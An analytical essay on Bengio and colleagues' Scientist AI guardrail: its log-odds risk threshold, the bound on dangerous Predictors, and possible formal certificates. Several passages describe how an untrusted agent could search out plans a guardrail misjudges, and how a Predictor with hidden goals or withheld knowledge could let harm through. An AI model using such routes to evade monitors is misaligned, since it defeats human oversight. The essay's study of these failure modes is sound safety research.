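| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions when $C$ is small, many when it is 10% |
| Averages over the posterior | No explosions when $C$ is small, frequent ones when it is larger |
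| Highest risk on the list, $\alpha$ near 0 | Rejects almost every arm: few explosions, little reward |
| Highest risk on the list, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Highest risk on the list, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm: frequent explosions |
| Theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the list with a small $\alpha$ |

A 10% limit on the risk of each step is unsafe even if the guardrail calculates that risk correctly, because 25 steps that each carry a 10% risk of an explosion give a 93% chance of at least one.

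Each hidden list had a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.0001 for 90% confidence. The guardrail blocked nearly everything when $\alpha$ was near zero. Middling values let the agent earn rewards, but the theorem no longer guaranteed anything and the simple average did about as well. At large values, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that explode half the time. The experiment agrees with the theory, but it gives little reason to expect a guardrail that is both guaranteed and useful.

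Outside such toy problems, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate it, and they ask how to prevent an agent from finding loopholes in the estimates.

### When the guardrail blocks an answer

The 2026 design compares two estimates by the Predictor, the probability of a harmful event $H$ if the system releases its answer $q$ and the probability if it releases nothing. People have to choose $H$, for instance "the system has copied itself to an outside server". Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In a context $c$, the excess is

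$$\Delta=\mathrm{logit}\,Q\bigl(H\mid c,\mathrm{do}(\text{release }q)\bigr)-\mathrm{logit}\,Q\bigl(H\mid c,\mathrm{do}(\text{release nothing})\bigr),$$

or zero if this is negative. The guardrail withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold, which they also call $\alpha$.

If an answer raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise from about $-6.9$ to $-4.6$, an excess of 2.3. A rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million also gives 2.3, because the odds grow about tenfold in both cases. The scale is sensitive to small risks, which is useful for preventing catastrophes. But a rise from 50% to 90% gives only 2.2, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2.3 would release that answer. When the background risk is high, the threshold has to be much lower.

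The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. If a doctor asks whether a patient is having an allergic reaction, withholding the answer may do more harm than giving it. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis.

Answers that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable risk. If each one raises the log-odds by 0.01 and the effects add up, a thousand answers raise them by 10, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%. A second threshold, $A_{\mathrm{safe}}$, therefore covers the whole period of use. How to divide it among individual answers is still an open question, though one suggestion is a running risk budget.

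### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its own guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than $A_{\mathrm{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities in this comparison come from the ideal posterior $P_n$, not from the Predictor. So a Predictor can be dangerous because it rates harmful answers as harmless and its guardrail lets them through.

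Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with nearly the same training score $J$, which measures the distance from $P_n$. They then define two numbers:

- $R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ describes networks before training, when their weights are still random. In each band, some fraction of them is dangerous, and $R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ is the largest of these fractions.
- $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$ is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band, at any step.

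Theorem 5.26 is that at every step of training

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\ \le\ C_{\mathrm{bad}}\cdot R_{\mathrm{shell}}.$$

If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

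The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\mathrm{bad}}R_{\mathrm{shell}}$, and the overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher. The proof uses bands because training is supposed to move networks towards better scores. The bound still holds after such a move because $R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ already covers the worst band.

All the difficulty is in showing that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly, and they offer informal arguments instead.

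### Harm from many errors and harm from one

Their argument for a small $R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ begins with the kind of harm they have in mind, which requires many coordinated errors or very large ones. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and $H$ is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at first. The chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, and the guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical messages per user. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be

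$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors are often far from independent. A network that has learned to treat messages in a friendly tone as harmless may make all 10,000 errors for that reason. If 1% of the Predictors in some band had learned this rule and were dangerous because of it, $R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ would be at least 1%.

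Some disasters need only one error. For example, a Predictor used as a guardrail for a DNA synthesiser may enable an epidemic by wrongly approving a single sequence. The theorem applies to such a Predictor, because the definition of "dangerous" doesn't mention coordination. However, the argument that dangerous Predictors are extremely rare doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that causing harm takes many coordinated errors.

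An untrusted agent behind the guardrail can also supply the coordination by trying many plans, learning which ones the Predictor misjudges and combining them. This can happen even if the Predictor has no hidden plan, as long as it makes enough scattered mistakes for the agent to find. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their analysis, although the first planned use of Scientist AI is to guard other AI systems.

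### How rare dangerous Predictors are

An appendix supports the claim of rarity with geometry. Picture the Predictors in one band as points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, one dimension for each question and its error. Suppose that $m$ of the questions matter for the harm, and that a Predictor is dangerous only if these account for at least a share $v$ of its total squared error. If the points are spread evenly, the average share is $m/d$, and the fraction of points with a share of $v$ or more is at most

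$$\exp\left[-\frac d2\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

If 100 of 10,000 questions matter, the average share is 1%, and the fraction of points with a share of 5% or more is below $10^{-89}$.

A real network's errors aren't spread evenly, because the same weights produce all its answers and a change that affects one affects many others. Bengio and colleagues concede that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly change the training score. Counting dangerous networks in a random sample doesn't work either, because networks with random weights almost never predict well. The sample would contain almost none from the bands that a trained Predictor reaches.

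### Whether training favours dangerous Predictors

Consequence invariance, the ban on rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its answers, supports the claim that $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$ is small. Without such rewards, nothing in training directly favours dangerous networks over others with the same score. Dangerous networks might still share some property that training does favour, such as small gradients, the quantities that determine how each training step changes the weights.

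Bengio and colleagues express the strength of this accidental link as a number $K$, with $C_{\mathrm{bad}}\le e^K$. They expect $K$ to grow with the number of errors the harm requires, not with the number of all possible questions. If $K$ were 100 in the example above, training could multiply the dangerous fraction by about $10^{43}$ and still leave it below $10^{-46}$. The argument can therefore hold even with an enormous bias in training, but only if dangerous Predictors are as rare as the geometry suggests.

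In the online discussion *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant gives a reason to expect hidden planners. They argue that the model that best fits past observations may itself be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects), because consequentialists are more general than collections of simple rules.

If that is right, $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$ could still be small. The problem would be in $R_{\mathrm{shell}}$, since a large share of all networks with very good scores might contain a planner. A Predictor that contains a planner is dangerous only if its answers about harm also differ from the posterior's, and a Predictor with a perfect score has no such differences. The dangerous case is a network that answers almost everything correctly but differs from the posterior on a few questions about harm.

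### Hidden goals and latent knowledge

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a deviation would make the network less accurate. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But the loss of accuracy may be tiny. Suppose questions about safety make up 1% of the training score, and the 10,000 fatal misjudgements are a millionth of those questions. The misjudgements then affect one hundred-millionth of the score, which is too little for training to remove them reliably. The argument that the network won't have hidden goals therefore depends mainly on such goals being rare.

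They also rely on the Explainer, which has to put the hidden facts behind an answer into words. If a network predicts that an agent will deceive its users, "the agent intends to deceive" should appear among the sampled facts, where an auditor can see it. A made-up explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

This is Bengio and colleagues' partial answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the gap between what a model represents internally and what it answers. A network may also hold information that it can't express in words. They accept that the Explainer doesn't reveal this information, but argue that a hidden planner would still have to cause the coordinated errors that the theorem covers.

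In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the more modest claim that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust it when it is confident. A related result in the 2026 paper is that the share of questions on which the Predictor is unjustifiably confident shrinks towards zero as training continues. An example of such an error is estimating a risk at below 1% when its posterior probability is above 2%. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask, and rare errors can remain at any finite stage of training.

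Withholding information can also make a guardrail unsafe. If the network has information about a dangerous plan but reports only the background risk, the excess risk is zero and the guardrail lets the plan go ahead.

### What the posterior fails to recognise

The posterior is both the target of training and the standard for deciding which Predictors are dangerous. If a new solvent is poisonous but nothing in the data suggests it, the posterior gives a low probability of harm, and a Predictor that recommends the solvent counts as safe because it agrees with the posterior. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

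The 2024 bounds partly address this problem, because a plausible theory on which the solvent is poisonous would raise the estimate. The 2026 guardrail instead uses the posterior average, which was 3% rather than 20% in the example with theories A to D. Its designers recommend wider safety margins where the Predictor's estimates are uncertain, but margins for the network's errors don't cover the chance that the posterior itself is wrong.

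A separate condition is that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk below $A_{\mathrm{safe}}$. This condition could fail even if every probability were right, because the small risks the guardrail permits add up. Predictors close to the posterior would then probably be dangerous too, and $R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ could be close to 1 in the best band.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the argument about $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its risk approaches the posterior's risk, which this condition keeps within the limit. The result does not assume anything about which networks training favours, but it guarantees nothing about the risk at any particular stage of training.

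Bengio and colleagues argue that the posterior would not become malicious even if it assigned high probability to the hypothesis that a malicious agent produced the data. They reason that a model of such an agent would predict the harm the agent intends, which would make the guardrail stricter. This seems right for the exact posterior, since it has no mechanism that selects its answers for their effects.

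### The proposed tests

The theorem suggests an experiment in which researchers train many Predictors from different random starting points, sort them by score, and have attackers look for dangerous ones in each score band. Researchers could also test whether gradients or other quantities available to the training process predict which networks are dangerous. If so, $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$ may be large. Bengio and colleagues also propose using methods from statistical physics to explore score bands that random networks rarely reach.

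Tests could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but finding none would prove little, as Bengio and colleagues say. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one training run in a million yields a dangerous Predictor would require about three million runs without a failure. Testers would also need a substitute for the definition of "dangerous", because it refers to a posterior that nobody can compute.

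### The theorem and a certificate

The theorem bounds the probability, before training, that a training run will go wrong. Even a bound of one in a million would describe training runs in general, much as a factory's defect rate describes its products. When LawZero finishes training a particular Predictor, a customer gets no certificate for that network that would fail a check if its training had gone wrong.

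A proof certificate for the network would have to establish a claim about its actual weights, for example that for every question $x$ about harm,

$$Q(H\mid x)\ \ge\ P_n(H\mid x)-\varepsilon.$$

No checker can test this claim today, because the network would be far too large for current verifiers and the claim contains $P_n$, which nobody can calculate.

One could easily write the proof of Theorem 5.26 in Lean, and Lean's kernel would then confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. One of those assumptions would be the limit on $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$, and the proof would contain no evidence for any particular value of that limit. The theorem has the form of a level 9 guarantee on the verifier scale of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, which is an upper bound on the probability of failure, but it doesn't give a number for the bound. LawZero fairly describes the paper as a formal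 case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

The Explainer and the Predictor resemble a prover and a checker, but the Predictor is learned, so it becomes less reliable as arguments get longer. If it judges each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges all the steps of a 50-step argument correctly only about 60% of the time. A capable agent that searches for arguments the Predictor will accept will also tend to find ones it accepts by mistake. A sound kernel accepts only valid steps, so a 50-step proof is as reliable as a one-step proof, and no amount of searching will find a false proof that the kernel accepts.

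### Where formal certificates could be added

Some parts of Scientist AI are ordinary programs, so proofs about them are feasible. The most useful proofs would cover the scaffold. A certificate could establish that no answer leaves the system unless the guardrail has evaluated it and estimated an excess below $\alpha$. The estimate could still be wrong, but a programming error could not let an answer bypass the guardrail.

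Developers could also prove that the training program reads only the fixed dataset and random numbers, so no results from deployed answers can reach it. A receipt from a zero-knowledge virtual machine could in principle show that the deployed weights came from this program, though producing one for a large training run would probably take a great deal of computation. These proofs would cover only part of the ban on rewarding consequences, because a developer could still train ten Predictors and keep the one whose published forecasts had the most welcome effects.

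Certificates could also be used for the dataset. Before anything is added as a fact, a checker could require a formal proof of every mathematical statement and rerun every program, although measurements would still depend on instruments and the people who use them.

For a small problem, even the 2024 risk bound could have a certificate. In the bandit experiment, the certificate would list the 1,024 theories with their posterior probabilities and risks. A short program would recalculate these values and confirm the highest risk on the guardrail's list. The prior and the assumption that the true theory is among the 1,024 would remain in the trusted base.

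At run time, a program can compare the Predictor's answers with one another. For example, the probability that a plan causes both a fire and an injury can't exceed the probability that it causes a fire. If the Predictor's answers violate this rule, the scaffold can withhold the answer. Such checks detect inconsistent answers, but they miss wrong answers that are consistent with one another.

Where an action has a precise specification, the scaffold could require a proof as well as a low risk estimate. For a payment, the agent would have to prove that the amount is within the balance, and the Predictor would estimate the probability that the invoice is genuine. All these safeguards protect only the systems that include them. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* notes that no theorem about training can prevent someone from connecting the same Predictor to their own scaffold.
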